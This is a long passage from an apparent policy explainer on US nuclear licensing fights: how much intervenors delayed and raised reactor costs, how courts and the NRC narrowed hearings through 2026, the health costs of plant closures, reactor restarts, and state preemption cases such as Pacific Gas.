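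The plants in both studies differed in more than whether anyone opposed them. Of the applications filed in 1970, five uncontested ones took an average of 30 months to win a permit and six contested ones took 40. But the slowest contested case, Limerick in Pennsylvania, took 51 months mainly because a river commission had to approve its cooling water. Forked River in New Jersey, which nobody contested, took 37 months, and the AEC spent 26 of them assembling a licensing board. Opponents may also have chosen plants with problems, such as a nearby fault or large population, that the staff would have reviewed slowly anyway.

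Intervenors seldom caused delay through procedural tricks. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, a later article that reworks the thesis, found that cases where intervenors raised severe accidents took about 11 months longer than otherwise similar ones. Disputes over quality assurance, security or evacuation plans added about 7 months, while arguments over evidence, deadlines or a board's alleged bias had no measurable effect. Boards let intervenors discuss the accident questions before ruling that they did not belong in a single plant's hearing. Cohen concluded that the delays came mostly from the regulator's uncertainty about reactor safety. If so, the extra months allowed a more careful review, although major intervenors won a significant change on only about 4 percent of the issues they raised.

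Comparing contested with uncontested plants also misses delays that spread from one case to another. Nobody contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's application for its Hartsville plants, but the plants were delayed about three months when a court ruling in other groups' cases made the NRC stop issuing permits. The Calvert Cliffs ruling had the same effect on a larger scale. Cohen's yearly estimates of licensing time probably include some of this spillover, but they also include the effect of the AEC's growing caseload.

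Some writers think hearings mattered even less. Regulatory Assistance Project (2008), a group that advises utility regulators, points out that construction continued during operating licence hearings, and counts only Shoreham and Seabrook as plants that hearings delayed. That count omits Palisades, which stood finished and idle during its hearing. But the reasoning is sound for most other plants, because a hearing became very expensive when it held up a finished plant, and this seldom happened.

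### Rules for every plant

In the 1970s, regulators and engineers added requirements much faster than intervenors contested permits. Engineering standards for nuclear equipment rose from 400 in 1970 to 1,800 in 1978, and the NRC's guides and positions rose from 4 to 304, according to the nuclear engineer Touran (2020). The amounts of concrete, steel and cable in a plant roughly doubled between 1973 and 1978, because builders had to protect plants against earthquakes, flying debris and pipes that whip when they break.

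The physicist Bernard Cohen (1990) made the strongest claim about these rules in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*. He estimated that during the 1970s longer construction had roughly doubled the final cost of a plant, and that the cost of the work, after inflation, had also doubled. Multiplying the two, he concluded that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost. He blamed public fear and political pressure for the tightening, so on his account opponents were responsible for much of it. But he attributed all of the growth to regulation, including growth caused by delays that utilities chose and work that contractors botched.

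Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of nuclear power, tried to control for some of these factors in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He compared 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 with 116 coal-fired units from about the same years. After inflation, the cost per kilowatt rose 142 percent for reactors and 68 percent for coal. Coal plants had no reactor licensing hearings, so much of the nuclear increase may have come from pressures that any large power plant faced. But coal plants had to add expensive pollution controls in those years, so the comparison is imperfect.

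In Komanoff's regressions, the best predictor of a reactor's cost was how many reactors the industry had already built. He argued that each new plant gave regulators more experience of what could go wrong, and that they tightened the rules to keep the total risk from growing with the industry. On this theory, costs would have risen even if nobody had intervened. But anti-nuclear sentiment and project size grew steadily through the decade along with the number of reactors, so their effects are hard to separate in the regressions. An industry spokesman told the Christian Science Monitor, in *King Coal*, that costs would level off, but they kept rising.

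New rules often applied to plants already under construction. Ehrlich found that utilities had designed only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor when the NRC reviewed it for a construction permit, so engineers designed the rest as the requirements changed. Slow projects faced more new rules than fast ones, and those rules slowed them further. When a study finds delay and high cost together, it is therefore hard to tell which came first.

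Intervenors were partly responsible for two of the main changes, the core cooling criteria and full environmental review. Accidents prompted others. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire protection rules, which Ehrlich expected to cost about $1 million per reactor. Three Mile Island led to far more. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus, one of Lovering's co-authors, writes that costs soared after the accident for the plants then under construction, about a third of the US fleet. Opponents did not cause the accident, but they used it in hearings and campaigns for years afterwards, so it is nearly impossible to separate their influence on the plants of the 1980s from the accident's.

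Opposition could also raise costs through state politics, without intervention in a federal hearing. Benson (2020), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. This suggests that the extra cost was specific to nuclear power. But Benson had few non-nuclear plants for comparison and no direct measure of local opposition, and calls the evidence only suggestive.

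### Demand, money and management

After a utility had its construction permit, hearings and regulators caused only a small part of the delay. Ehrlich studied 84 reactors under construction in August 1977 and found that their owners had pushed back the date for loading fuel by an average of 26 months. The plants were on average only 27 percent complete.

| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of all delay |
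|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government action, including courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labor and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Older delays with no recorded reason | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC accounted for about two of the five months of government delay. Much of the rest came from voters and courts. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants, and the owner of the Callaway reactors postponed them. Ehrlich's figure for intervention in licensing leaves out this kind of public opposition.

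Utilities sometimes had their own reasons to go slowly. After the 1973 oil embargo, electricity use grew much less than they had forecast, and the owner of the four Shearon Harris reactors in North Carolina postponed them by an average of 54 months. At Nine Mile Point in New York, intervenors argued that energy conservation would reduce the need for a second reactor. The licensing board ruled for the utility, which then delayed the plant by a year because demand had fallen short. A long hearing in such a case might have cost the owner very little.

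Regulatory risk could have caused some of the financing delays by frightening lenders. Ehrlich mostly rejected this explanation because the delays bunched in late 1974 and early 1975, when utilities of all kinds struggled to borrow. A study by New York's utility regulator also found that investors did not discount a utility's securities for using nuclear fuel instead of coal. However, Ehrlich's results come from before the accident, and lenders had more to fear afterwards.

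The fullest engineering breakdown points to how builders organized their work. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced changes in each component of reactor costs and found that later plants of the same design usually cost more than the first. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site. A Cato Institute summary of the study reports that costs more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. Crews also placed much less concrete and steel per hour, and the study linked about 30 percent of this fall in productivity to safety requirements.

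That 30 percent is not a share of the plant's total cost. The soft costs also include some costs of regulation, because some supervision exists to meet rules on inspections and records. The study's method can show that a crew worked slowly, but not whether a bad drawing, a new NRC guide or a lawsuit slowed it down. Zimmer's owners had to stop work because of faulty work by their own contractors, and a cost breakdown would record much of the resulting expense in the same categories.

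### Countries with little intervention

France offers a rough check. A single state-owned utility built most of its reactors to a few standard designs, and opponents had no equivalent of the American licensing hearing. French overnight costs rose, but much less than American ones. Lovering and colleagues found that South Korea's costs fell, and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

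Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disputed that conclusion in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of a plant that takes a decade to build. They also argued that the French figures, which came from the national auditor, omitted €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs and cut the interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. South Korea's numbers came from its own nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. In their reading of the data, costs rose from the 1970s onward in almost every country, including Canada, India and West Germany.

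Evidence from both sides makes it hard to blame American hearings for most of the cost growth. If Koomey and colleagues are right, costs rose in countries with very different licensing systems. If Lovering and colleagues are right, the United States did unusually badly, but it also differed from France and South Korea in having dozens of utilities, many building their first reactor to a design of their own. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) compared French and American reactors and found that building fewer designs at once shortened construction, and that costs fell when the same architect-engineer repeated a design. These effects could explain much of the gap even if intervenors played no part.

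The timing also suggests a wider cause. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) found that costs in seven countries went from falling quickly to rising quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. Anti-nuclear movements also crossed borders, so opponents may still have contributed. A country can avoid the increase, since China's construction costs have stayed fairly steady since the 2000s, according to a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. But China built standard designs in quick succession, used state finance and allowed little organized opposition, so we can't tell from its case which of these mattered most.

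### What share belongs to intervenors?

For plants finished before Three Mile Island, if a reactor's cost rose from about $750 to $2,150 per kilowatt, a 3 percent premium for hearings accounts for about a twentieth of the increase. At a plant that a major intervenor fought, the 10 percent premium accounts for about a seventh. Even 22 percent, the top of Cohen's range, would account for only a little over a quarter. These shares are rough because the calculation mixes overnight costs with estimates that include interest, but the conclusion that hearings caused a minor part of the increase is fairly secure.

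The cost of general safety rules that intervenors helped to bring about is much less certain. It could easily exceed the cost of the hearings, because one rule could require changes at every plant in the country. Measuring it would require knowing which rules regulators would have written anyway, and when. The hearing estimate is also out of date for plants completed in the 1980s, because averages from the 1970s don't reflect cases like Shoreham and Seabrook, which accrued interest while their finished reactors stood idle.

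## Where did nuclear licensing fights backfire?

The clearest setback for intervenors was that, between 1978 and 2026, courts, Congress, presidents and the NRC removed or weakened most of the procedural tools that had worked at Palisades, Byron and Shoreham. People's health also suffered when coal, oil and gas plants made up for reactors that never ran, although most of the closures that researchers have studied had other causes. There is much less evidence that opponents made the reactors themselves more dangerous. Since 2022, governments and companies have also begun to reverse closures, including one that opponents had negotiated.

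### Courts and the NRC narrow the hearings

By 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, which had decided Calvert Cliffs, had ruled against the regulator in two more cases. In the first, the AEC had licensed the Vermont Yankee reactor and then written a general rule on the environmental effects of handling spent fuel, so that licensing boards would not have to weigh them for each plant. The AEC took comments on the rule but did not let opponents cross-examine witnesses, and the court found the procedure inadequate. In the second, which concerned two reactors planned at Midland, Michigan, the court held that the regulator should have looked harder at energy conservation as an alternative.

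In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed both rulings. It held unanimously that judges could not require the NRC to give parties more than the minimum procedures guaranteed by law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which quotes the Court's complaint about "judicial intervention run riot". The Court also faulted the Midland intervenors for mentioning conservation without giving the regulator enough evidence to act on. It sent the spent-fuel rule back to the appeals court, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. The appeals court struck the rule down again, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983.

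The decision did not overturn Calvert Cliffs, so the NRC still had to review environmental effects. But intervenors could no longer ask a sympathetic court to require hearing procedures beyond those Congress had provided. An agency could settle a disputed question in one general rule, without cross-examination, and then keep that question out of every later hearing. This approach still works. Patel (2026) reported in *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* that an appeals court had approved the NRC's use of one generic analysis of severe accidents when it renews licences.

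Local refusals to take part in emergency planning provoked a more direct backlash from the federal government. In November 1987, with Shoreham and Seabrook both stalled, the NRC changed its rule so that a utility could submit its own plan where a state or county would not take part. The NRC would presume that, in a real accident, officials would do their best to protect the public and would generally follow the utility's plan. Officials could rebut this presumption with an adequate plan of their own, but not simply by promising to do nothing. A year later, President Reagan's Executive Order 12657 directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency to help utilities plan and to fill in for state and local governments that declined to take part.

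Opponents replied that the NRC was counting on the cooperation of officials who had just refused to cooperate, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1988. The rule let Seabrook open, and it would have let Shoreham open if New York had not already bargained for its closure. A county that refuses to provide police for a nuclear plant today can still embarrass the owner, but it probably can't block the licence.

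In 1989 the NRC's new combined licence moved nearly all disputes ahead of construction, which removed the leverage opponents had used to win cooling towers at Palisades. An appeals court upheld the new process, and Congress wrote it into law in 1992.

The combined licence did not make reactors cheap. The two new reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, got their licences in 2012 and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of roughly $14 billion. No contested hearing delayed fuel loading at either one. In South Carolina, the owners abandoned two similar reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The reform achieved less than its supporters had expected, which strengthens the case that hearings were a minor cause of high costs.

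The NRC had also tightened its test for contentions in 1989, and in 2004 it made informal hearings the default. In these hearings, board members usually question the witnesses, and the parties only suggest questions. Under that system, Myron Cherry would have needed the board's special permission for the cross-examination that drew out the AEC experts' doubts in the core cooling hearing. The Supreme Court made being admitted as a party more important in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). It held that Texas and a landowning company could not challenge a waste storage licence in court because neither had become a party to the NRC's proceeding. Someone whom the NRC turns away can contest that refusal, but generally cannot challenge the licence itself.

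### Deadlines since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, aims to speed up nuclear licensing. For certain combined licences, mainly those that reuse an approved design at an existing site, the act requires the NRC to finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting the application, finish any hearing within two years, and decide within 25 months. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further, limiting decisions on any new reactor to 18 months and decisions on whether an existing reactor may keep running to one year.

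The order blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks at too high a price, and told it to streamline public hearings. The agency began in November 2025, when NRC (2025) dropped some procedural rules without asking for comment, on the ground that the change did not affect outsiders' substantive rights. In March 2026 it proposed a broader revision, NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), which would change contested hearings in several ways:

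- Someone who wants a hearing would have 30 days in most cases to show that the licence could affect them. They would have 60 days to file contentions on the most complex applications, 45 on most others, including licence renewals, and 30 on the most hurried.
- The applicant would answer on the merits, with evidence, before the board decided whether to admit a contention. Intervenors could reply with evidence of their own, but would have only seven days.
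- A late contention would not hold up a licence until the board found good cause for the lateness. After a set closing date, it would also have to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.
- Only a lawyer could represent an organization, though individuals could still speak for themselves.

The NRC's proposal to require that parties be represented by lawyers would have shut out Juanita Ellis, a non-lawyer who represented CASE against Comanche Peak for years. The NRC says untrained representatives often misunderstand its procedures and waste everyone's time. The proposal would also make extensions harder to get. The agency has granted them because an application was complex or a party was busy with another case, but a party would now need an extraordinary event such as illness. If the extension might delay the whole case, the circumstances would have to be "unavoidable and extreme".

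The NRC announced its final contested hearing rule on October 30, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the rule creates three tracks, which should finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Boards will begin a hearing as soon as practicable after admitting a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its blog *Up & Atom*, expects shorter cases in exchange for more work at the start.

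That timing could hurt intervenors more than the shorter deadlines. At Byron and Comanche Peak, the most damaging evidence came from inspections and workers' accounts after construction was well under way. An intervenor who must present its case before the staff has finished checking the application will have less evidence. The rule allows for new information, but the intervenor has to act on it quickly.

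The NRC has also changed the hearing that Congress required in 1957 for every new reactor, whether or not anyone objected. It used to come near the end of the review, as a check on the staff's work. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) first removed the requirement for specific environmental findings, and the agency then moved the hearing to the start of the review. TMIA, a citizens' group formed near Three Mile Island, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing now comes 30 days after the NRC accepts an application. At that point there is no safety review to examine, and a staff member runs the session, which has no binding result. According to the NRC, its chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that an early hearing gives the public a better view of the process. Both may be right, since an early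 hearing can inform the public without checking the staff's work.

A direct final rule also reduces the role of the independent committee of reactor experts, which will concentrate on new kinds of reactors and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The intervenors of the 1970s were only partly responsible for this. Congress and the president also wanted more electricity, lower emissions and an industry able to compete with Russia's and China's. But people kept complaining about obstructive hearings for decades after the hearings had become rare. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) still described the old procedure as formal, slow, expensive and sometimes taken up with issues that hardly affected safety. The NRC estimated that its March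 proposal would save the government, industry and public $51.7 million over five years, less than a fifth of one percent of what Vogtle cost. That estimate mostly covers the burden of litigation and leaves out the value of opening a plant sooner, but it does not suggest that hearings were crippling the industry.

An intervenor with a specific, well-supported objection can still influence a project. A group with members near the plant can ask for a hearing, file its contentions with expert evidence, argue them before an independent board, and appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. It can propose a better cooling system or point out a missing analysis, and the applicant may change the design to avoid a fight. But the board's decision normally takes effect during an appeal. To stop the licence in the meantime, a challenger must show either great and imminent harm that no later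 ruling could repair, or a near certainty of winning.

Some intervenors doubt that anyone at the NRC still listens to them. The agency has approved four small reactors next to a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the technical arm of the 1972 coalition, objected that the reactors lack containment buildings and called the approval a sign of a broken agency.

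### What replaced the reactors

When a reactor closed or never opened in the 1970s and 1980s, a coal plant often made the electricity instead. Opponents who delayed a reactor to protect the public could therefore expose people downwind of a coal plant to more pollution.

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut all five reactors at its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants because of safety concerns. In *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017), the economist Edson Severnini compared areas where coal plants increased their output the most with other areas, before and after the shutdown. Coal replaced the lost nuclear power almost one for one, particle pollution rose near the busiest coal plants, and average birth weight in the most affected places fell by about 134 grams.

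That is a large drop, not far below the 150 to 250 grams that doctors usually associate with smoking during pregnancy. The estimate comes from a small number of places, so another change there in the same months could explain part of it. The evidence that coal replaced the lost nuclear power is much stronger. But the TVA, not intervenors, shut down these reactors, when the NRC and some of the TVA's own employees doubted that they were safe. The study therefore shows the harm a shutdown can do but provides little evidence about licensing hearings. *Considering the nuclear option* (2020), by Adler, Jha and Severnini, weighs the social costs of US nuclear power since 1970 against its hidden benefits, such as cleaner air.

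Opponents were more responsible for the loss of the Zimmer and Shoreham reactors, and the harm can be roughly estimated. Each reactor was to have a capacity of about 800 megawatts and, at 70 percent output, would have produced about 5 terawatt-hours a year. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated deaths from air pollution in Europe at 24.5 per terawatt-hour for coal, 18.4 for oil and 2.8 for gas, against about 0.05 for nuclear. At those rates, replacing one such reactor would cause about 120 deaths a year with coal, 90 with oil and 14 with gas.

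Zimmer's owners turned it into a coal plant, which ran for three decades. The toll was probably lower than 120 a year, because the converted plant had equipment to remove sulfur. Long Island relied heavily on oil when Shoreham closed and later used more gas. The calculation also assumes that the NRC could have made Zimmer safe to run, which the plant's owners doubted.

San Onofre, in southern California, is a more recent case in which a hearing did matter. Tubes in its new steam generators wore out far too soon, and the operator, Southern California Edison, shut both reactors in January 2012 and later proposed to restart one at reduced power. In May 2013 the environmental group Friends of the Earth persuaded a licensing board that the restart plan amounted to a licence change, which meant the public could demand a hearing. Edison retired the plant the next month, citing the prospect of further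 delay. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman estimated in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (2016) that the closure raised the cost of generating electricity by about $350 million in its first year and added 9 million tons of carbon dioxide. The defective equipment was the main cause of the closure, but without the board's ruling Edison might well have tried to run one reactor.

New York had a similar experience after Indian Point closed. The plant's two reactors had produced roughly 16 terawatt-hours a year, mostly for New York City and its suburbs. Fossil fuels generated about 70 percent of the electricity produced in that part of the state in 2019 and about 90 percent in 2021, after both reactors had closed. Efficient gas plants replacing all of Indian Point's output would emit 6 to 7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Supporters of the closure had expected energy savings,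 new wind farms and a cable carrying hydropower from Quebec to fill the gap, but the cable was not due until 2026. The owner, Entergy, gave mainly financial reasons for closing the plant, so the state and Riverkeeper are responsible for only part of the increase in fossil fuel generation.

Germany closed its reactors by political decision, on a scale that makes the costs easier to see. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used plant and market data to model how the power system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

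Intervenors answered at the time that utilities had exaggerated future demand and that conservation could replace many new plants, as the Midland intervenors tried to show. They were largely right about demand, given how slowly electricity use grew after 1973. Cancelling a reactor that nobody needed did not by itself cause more coal burning. But a finished reactor has very low fuel costs, so running it would have displaced coal or oil even if demand had not grown. The health argument is therefore stronger against opponents who kept a completed plant shut than against those who stopped one before construction.

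### Did the fights make reactors less safe?

Critics of intervention make three claims about safety. The first is that delay kept older and more dangerous plants in service. This is partly true of coal plants, as the Tennessee Valley shows, but the evidence for reactors is weak. Utilities in the 1970s ordered new reactors to meet growing demand, and seldom to replace old ones. Some early reactors closed anyway because their owners would not pay to meet newer standards. Indian Point's first reactor shut in 1974 because its emergency cooling did not meet the regulator's requirements. Humboldt Bay, in northern California, shut in 1976 and never reopened because earthquake protection would have cost too much. Newer designs could be safer, but the United States still depends on reactors designed in the 1960s and 1970s. The cost of building Vogtle explains this better than hearings do.

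A second claim is that constant redesign led builders to make mistakes. At Diablo Canyon, for example, engineers reanalyzed the plant after the discovery of the Hosgri fault. The plant's two reactors are mirror images of each other, and the engineers mistakenly used one unit's drawings to calculate how strong some supports in the other had to be. The company found the error in September 1981, days after the NRC issued a low-power licence, and the NRC suspended the licence in November. A simpler, more stable design process might have avoided the error.

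However, the reanalysis was a response to the fault and would have been necessary even if nobody had opposed the plant. Redesign also does not explain most of the bad construction of the period. Congress asked the NRC to find out why quality had failed at plants such as Zimmer and Midland. The agency's 1984 study, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, mainly blamed utility managers who lacked nuclear experience and did not control their contractors. Florida Power and Light built the second reactor at St. Lucie under the same changing rules, including those that followed Three Mile Island, and finished it in about six years.

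The last claim is that adversarial hearings made companies and regulators defensive, so they hid problems instead of fixing them. The AEC's advice to its witnesses never to disagree with established policy fits this claim well. If an engineer writes down a doubt, an opponent's lawyer may later read it aloud at a hearing. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, partly so that operators will be candid. American reactors became much more reliable over the following decade.

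Companies were also secretive where opponents had no comparable hearings. In Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years. But the critics' best evidence also comes from Japan. The Japanese parliament's investigation of the 2011 Fukushima accident found that TEPCO had resisted tougher rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits. The company's own reform task force said in 2012 that it had worried that new protections against severe accidents would alarm the public and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. Fear of opponents was only one reason for TEPCO's inaction, along with cost and complacency, and those opponents were using ordinary courts, not licensing hearings. Even so, any campaign that treats each safety improvement as an admission of past failure gives a company a reason to avoid improving.

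### Closures undone

In 2016 opponents of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant appeared to have won permanently. Pacific Gas and Electric agreed with Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council, labor unions and others to close the plant's two reactors when their licences expired in 2024 and 2025. To keep them running, the company would have needed a new state land lease and probably expensive changes to the cooling system. State regulators approved the closure in 2018.

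California reversed its position after rolling blackouts in August 2020. In September 2022, during a severe heat wave, the state enacted a law to keep the plant open until 2029 and 2030, with a loan of up to $1.4 billion. Friends of the Earth sued to hold the company to the agreement, and a San Francisco judge dismissed the case in August 2023. An agreement between private parties could bind the company only as long as the legislature did not override it.

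Companies have since set out to restart reactors that had already shut. Opponents had not closed any of these through licensing.

| Plant | Why the owner closed it | What brought it back | Part played by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | Power contract ended, May 2022 | State grants and a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion | Indirect, through forecasts of rising demand |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | Financial losses, September 2019 | A 20-year contract with Microsoft, announced in September 2024 | Decisive |
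| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Loss of its main contract, then storm damage, 2020 | A contract with Google, announced in October 2025 | Decisive |

Three Mile Island's Unit 1 stood beside the reactor that melted down in 1979 and ran for decades afterward. Its owner, Constellation, expects to spend about $1.6 billion to restart it and has renamed the site the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft agreed to buy the output to match the electricity its data centers use. At Palisades, the main buyers are rural electric cooperatives, and public money did more to support the restart than any technology company did. The NRC returned Palisades to operating status in August 2025, after its owner had told the agency the plant had closed for good.

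California decided in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open because of summer power shortages, and data centers had little to do with it. Their growth has since made it easier to argue for keeping old reactors running. Opponents cannot count on a closure lasting if the plant is still standing when demand for power returns. Microsoft's agreement to buy power from Three Mile Island supported a plan to restart a reactor there, but no such deal could revive Shoreham on Long Island, because its reactor has been dismantled.

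## What happened when states used their own permits to regulate reactor safety?

Courts struck down nearly every condition that a state or city wrote to protect people from a reactor's radiation. States did much better when they acted on matters Congress had left to them, such as electricity costs, land use and water supply. After 1983 they had good reason to cite those matters even when their concern was radiation. These grounds could stop a project, but they gave officials no way to ask for a safer one.

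### Minnesota's cap on radioactive releases

The Northern States Power Company built its Monticello reactor on the Mississippi, upstream of Minneapolis and St. Paul, under a construction permit that the AEC issued in 1967. Minnesota also required a waste disposal permit. In May 1969 its Pollution Control Agency issued one that limited radioactive releases to about 2 percent of what the AEC allowed, according to *Jurisdiction--Atomic Energy--Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation of Radioactive Air Pollution* (1970), a note in the Michigan Law Review. The company said it could not run the plant economically within that limit, and sued in August. Minnesota used an ordinary state permit to regulate the hazard itself, much as a city would if it required model evaluations in a data center's zoning permit.

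The company could have met both limits by obeying the stricter one, and the Atomic Energy Act did not expressly bar states from regulating a reactor's radiation. The case therefore depended on what Congress had implied. In the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), two of three federal appeals judges concluded that Congress had taken over the whole field of reactor safety. When Congress does that, a state rule is invalid even if it is compatible with the federal one.

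The majority relied mainly on a 1959 amendment that let the AEC transfer control over certain radioactive materials to a state by agreement, but barred it from transferring control over reactors. The judges reasoned that states would not have needed such agreements if they already had power over radiation. The amendment also preserved state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", which suggested that Congress had kept protection against radiation for the federal government. The majority also worried that an overly cautious state might stifle an industry Congress wanted to encourage.

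Judge Van Oosterhout dissented, arguing that the federal limits were a minimum and that states could set stricter ones. The judge reasoned that Congress knew how to displace state law explicitly and had chosen not to. At the 1959 hearings, a committee lawyer had asked whether the bill should settle Minnesota's claim that it could license reactors, and an AEC lawyer had preferred to leave such details to the courts. But the Supreme Court affirmed the majority's decision without an opinion. From then on, states could not demand stricter safety standards than the federal ones.

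Minnesota's cap probably still influenced the AEC. Most reactors released far less radioactivity than the rules allowed, and the dispute drew attention to the gap. In 1970, with the lawsuit pending, the AEC told plant owners to keep releases as low as practicable. In June 1971 it proposed design targets that would hold a neighbor's exposure to roughly 1 percent of the existing limit, in the same range as the cap it was opposing in court. The NRC adopted a version of those targets in 1975. Maryland, Michigan and Vermont had filed briefs in the Minnesota case, so the AEC could expect other states to try something similar.

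The AEC also faced pressure from outside Minnesota. In late 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, began arguing that radiation exposure at the federal limit would cause many thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. Their claim drew far more national attention than Minnesota's permit, and some of the AEC's own staff already favored lower releases. The state's cap was most likely one of several causes of the tighter rules, but it is hard to say how much it contributed.

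### California's economic argument

In 1976, a week before Californians voted on an initiative that would have severely limited nuclear power, their legislature passed three milder laws. The most important barred new reactors until a state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. In January 1978 the commission announced that it could not make that finding. The backers of Sundesert, a planned plant in southern California, cancelled it after failing to win an exemption, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (1979).

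California's attorney general thought federal law displaced the moratorium, and federal trial judge William Enright agreed. Enright warned that if courts judged these laws by their stated purposes, states could easily evade federal policy.

The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the moratorium unanimously in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), usually called *Pacific Gas*. The result surprised many observers, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1983). The justices held that Congress had given the federal government authority over whether a reactor is safe to build and run, while leaving states to decide whether they need the electricity, what kind of plant should produce it, where the plant may go and what customers will pay.

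California defended its law on economic grounds. It argued that spent fuel would pile up at reactors because the country had nowhere to send it. Once storage ran out, a utility might have to pay unpredictable sums or shut the plant, and its customers would bear the expense. The NRC had found it safe to keep licensing reactors in the meantime, but the Court reasoned that a plant could be a bad investment even if it was safe.

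Under the ruling, a state also could not ban reactors because it thought them unsafe, or regulate how a company built or ran one, even for reasons unrelated to safety. California's law did not regulate construction or operation, because it required only that a disposal method exist and set no standard for how good the method had to be. The utilities argued that the legislators had really acted out of fear of radiation. The justices declined to investigate, noting that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and accepted California's stated economic purpose.

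That part of the decision showed state officials how to defend a restriction on nuclear power. A legislature that worried about accidents could hold hearings on electricity rates, cite rates in its committee report, and expect judges to accept that reason. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes states avoiding laws about safety and focusing on whether nuclear power is needed and affordable. Minnesota, whose cap had failed, later banned new nuclear plants altogether. Connecticut tied new construction to a federally approved method of waste disposal, Hawaii requires a two-thirds vote in each house of its legislature, and Maine requires a referendum. Some of these laws are older than *Pacific Gas*, but the decision gave their defenders a better argument.

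The laws probably stopped few reactors, at least for the first 25 years. Every US reactor ordered between 1974 and the mid-2000s was cancelled, regardless of state. California's law covered only new plants, so it improved no existing ones and had no effect on Diablo Canyon, which was nearly ready to open.

### Stated reasons that judges did not believe

Officials could not protect a safety rule simply by calling it a land-use measure. New York City tried this before *Pacific Gas* with a rule that required a health certificate for a small research reactor at Columbia University. But the city's explanatory notes described a review of public health, and the health commissioner had refused the certificate because of possible radiation releases. A federal judge struck down the rule in late 1978.

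Utah tried less direct methods in the 1990s and 2000s, when a company planned to store spent fuel on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians. It restricted the police and fire services that a county could give the site, and removed stockholders' usual legal protection from a company's debts. A federal appeals court struck down the laws in 2004 because Utah could not show that it had acted for any reason other than safety.

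Vermont's case is the most instructive because recordings of its legislators survived. The Vermont Yankee reactor supplied about a third of the state's power. Entergy bought it in 2002 and needed a certificate from the state's utility board to run it. Laws passed in 2005 and 2006 transferred the main decisions to the legislature, so Entergy needed a favorable vote to operate the plant or store new spent fuel after March 21, 2012, when the plant's original federal licence expired. Applicants could appeal the board's refusals to the state's supreme court but had no way to appeal if the legislature didn't vote. In 2010, after a leak of radioactive tritium at the plant, the state senate voted down a bill that would have let the plant keep operating. The NRC renewed the federal licence anyway in March 2011, and Entergy sued the state a month later.

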